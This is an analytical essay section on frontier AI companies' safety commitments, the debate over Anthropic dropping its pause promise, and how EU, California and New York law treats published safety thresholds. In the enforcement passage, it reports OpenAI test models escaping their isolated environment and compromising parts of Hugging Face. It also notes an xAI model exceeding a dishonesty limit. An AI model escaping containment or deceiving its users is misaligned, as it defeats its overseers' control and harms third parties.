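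The claim about safety depends on whether a company at the front makes its rivals more careful. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where other companies copy a responsible practice once it helps Anthropic recruit people or win customers. The spread of safety frameworks partly supports this, since a dozen developers had followed or joined Anthropic within about two years. But an exception spread along with the thresholds, because all three companies also reserved the right to respond to careless rivals.

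Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability also speeds up the race to build superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can still influence others from second place, though less powerfully. If so, a pause would have reduced Anthropic's influence over safety but not eliminated it.

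A broader protest came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

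The signers include Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved without agreeing that it should have kept its promise. The number of signers is therefore better evidence of lost trust than of support for a unilateral pause.

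In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a narrower position. Soares is unsure whether a company may build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that it can do so more safely than its competitors. But Soares argues that a company that does so must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to force it to. In response, Amodei could cite the six-week delay and the call for legislation. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities.

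Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that rivals might not make the same promise. Its first policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote covering ordinary competitors, under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

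Anthropic therefore already had an escape clause for much of the problem it later cited as its reason for the rewrite. The clause applied only if a careless rival had appeared or was about to, and it required Anthropic to say so. By rewriting the policy first, Anthropic removed the duty to pause without having to show that any particular competitor was careless. The collective action problem is a good argument against an unconditional promise, but a weaker one against the conditional promise Anthropic had made.

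In fairness, the old clause might have come too late to help a company that had already paused and fallen behind. Anthropic also announced its change and gave its reasons, whereas xAI removed its numbers without explanation. Revising a promise that a company no longer expects to keep is more honest than leaving it in place until the company breaks it. But employees, customers and other developers had almost two and a half years to rely on the original commitment, and they now have reason to expect that Anthropic would revise its new ones under similar pressure.

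The remaining promises all require a company to know how careful its rivals are, but no company can inspect another's safeguards. Ortutay reports that Amodei now wants the government to act instead, by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

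## European and American rules on published safety thresholds

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a California law already required it to follow its own published safety framework. The law didn't prevent the change, because a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California, New York and the European Union have all turned some voluntary safety promises into legal duties, but they mostly let companies decide what to promise. If a similar law covered the company with the payments monitor, its board could still choose to limit missed forgeries to 25%, to 60% or not at all. But if the company published a limit of 25%, the state could penalize it for ignoring that limit.

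| | Who checks | What counts as a breach | Must the developer state an error rate? | May the developer change the number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | Not declaring accuracy, or selling a system that isn't accurate enough for its purpose | An accuracy figure, but not necessarily either error rate | Yes, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment |
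| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Breaking the AI Act's own duties, since the code is voluntary | No | Yes, with reasons given to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Not following the framework, not publishing required documents, not reporting incidents, or misleading the public | No | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | No, unless the new office requires it | Yes, as in California |

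### Declared accuracy in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 15, these systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, and developers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured this. Article 9 comes closer to an error tolerance, because it requires developers to test the systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand.

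Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open, which matters when harmful cases are rare. The payments monitor makes about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 actions, so it is 99% accurate. A monitor that never flagged anything would make ten mistakes and be 99.99% accurate. An authority could object that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for such a system, but a rule requiring both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate would avoid that dispute.

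Developers originally had until August 2, 2026, to comply. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules, which should now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Authorities will then be able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

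### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must define its *risk acceptance criteria* beforehand. For each risk, it normally sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards. If it isn't, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean delaying or withdrawing the model.

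If a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a virology test, and that its testers may underestimate the model's score by ten points, it should act when the measured score reaches 50%. But the code doesn't specify the size of the margin or limit how many harmful requests a safeguard may miss.

The developer must give the AI Office its framework and explain any later changes, while the public may see only a summary. The developer can therefore give the regulator a precise figure without publishing it. The AI Office has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026.

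### California: follow the framework or change it

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and judges whether they are adequate. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

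SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It therefore gives companies no reason to limit false positives. It doesn't require companies to publish a figure for misses either, but any figure they do publish falls under the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

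Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The smallest company that the full rules cover earns that much in less than 18 hours. The law doesn't specify whether releasing one model that exceeds a published limit is a single violation or many.

If SB 53 had been in force in August 2025, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 might have tested it, because the model exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty. xAI could have cited the limit's escape clause, and a court would then have had to decide whether a limit with such a broad exception counted as a limit.

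SB 53's rule on changes is also loose. It doesn't define "material modification" or set a standard for the justification, and it has nothing like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for new economic rules. A company can loosen its limit, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

### New York: a regulator that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of SB 53. The governor signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states' laws, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

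The amended New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) differs from California's in ways that could matter for error rates. A framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably make companies publish their safeguards' miss rates on a named test, but it is less clear that it could make them get approval before changing a limit.

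### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). This was the first prominent incident after SB 53 took effect, but it fell outside the law's reporting rules, which mostly define a reportable incident by death, injury or catastrophic damage. Scott Wiener, the law's author, regards the gap as a mistake, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

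SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI's failure to monitor those tests would breach that duty only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor them.

California turned to broader legal arguments, including public nuisance, which doesn't require a company to have promised anything. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), then sued in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also challenges OpenAI's safety claims as deceptive, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'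 in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which can include false claims about safety. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer of 2026. The subpoenas went out on October 14. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. These documents would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

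Curi reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, and that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC doesn't appear to have accused any of these companies of breaking the law. The inquiry shows that a federal agency will examine safety claims, but it isn't yet clear what the agency would do about a false one.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

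Suppose two companies release models whose safeguards miss 12% of harmful requests. One had published a limit of 5%, and the other had promised "robust safeguards". The state can show that the first company broke its promise just by comparing 12% with 5%. To act against the second, it would need experts to argue that safeguards with a 12% miss rate aren't robust. Lawyers at both companies would therefore advise against publishing a numerical limit in future.

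xAI's removal of both its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, fits this worry. But xAI had kept both numbers when it revised its framework to comply with SB 53, and having already exceeded one of them, it had a reason to drop that limit with or without a law. If the removal was a material modification, xAI also owed the public a justification, and its new framework doesn't give one.

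Anthropic weakened its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition as the reason. It also kept its numerical threshold for automated AI research when it rewrote the definition in July. A company that mainly wanted to avoid liability would probably have removed the threshold then. OpenAI and Google had already left numerical limits on safeguards out of their frameworks before the law existed.

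The incentive exists, but there is little evidence that it has changed what companies write. Outsiders would miss much of its effect, because they can't see a number that a company considered but decided not to publish.

The fines are probably too small to be the main deterrent. If a company would rather pay $1 million than delay a model, the fine gives it little reason to avoid making a precise promise or to keep one it has made. A larger fine would strengthen both incentives. Private lawsuits may worry companies more, since the victims who sued Apple relied on a safety design that it had published and then abandoned.

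Lawmakers considered direct remedies for vagueness and dropped them. An early RAISE draft from the New York State Senate required safety protocols to be specific enough for an outsider "to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that lawmakers first passed, omitted that clause but still required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The 2026 amendments removed the recording requirement and the ban, and cut the penalties by 90%.

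Amendments also weakened California's bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces earlier versions that required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year. The final version contains neither requirement. Without the requirement for specific detail, it has the same weakness as trial registers that accept a bare outline. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists later amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption.

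There is a reasonable case for starting this way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar Illinois law, argues that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is the right first step. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The report notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

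### Letting a regulator set the number

A regulator could instead set the tolerance itself, as banking regulators do with the Basel backtest. A company couldn't escape such a limit by wording its framework vaguely or by rewriting it.

The difficulty is choosing a threshold and a test that will still make sense in a year. If California had adopted xAI's 50% limit on the MASK honesty test in 2025, it would have written into law a test that counted obvious role-play as lying. Developers would also have had a stronger reason to train their models to pass that test.

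Alternatively, a company could propose the limit, and a regulator would have to approve any loosening. The FDA played a similar role with the eye-disease detector IDx-DR. Before raising its miss limit from 5% to 8%, an AI developer would have to run the old and new safeguards on the same tests and get approval. It could tighten the limit at any time without approval.

An approval rule alone, though, would give companies another reason to stay vague, because they would need permission to change a number only if they had published one. The law would also have to require companies to publish a maximum miss rate on a named test, even if each company could choose its own maximum.

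Requiring approval would also have drawbacks. Anthropic could still have tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 without approval. But it might have had to delay the August update to the biology classifier until it had shown a regulator that misses hadn't risen, and students and patients would then have waited longer for an improvement that was probably safe.

Regulators and lawmakers also face pressure. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, and both states cut their penalties before their laws took effect. Walker reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accuses leading AI companies of frightening Americans to get rules that would keep smaller competitors out. A costly approval process could keep them out, although a revenue threshold like California's would spare most small developers.

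New York may be the first state to try a stronger version, because its new office can write rules on reporting and publication. According to Cooley, SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable power.
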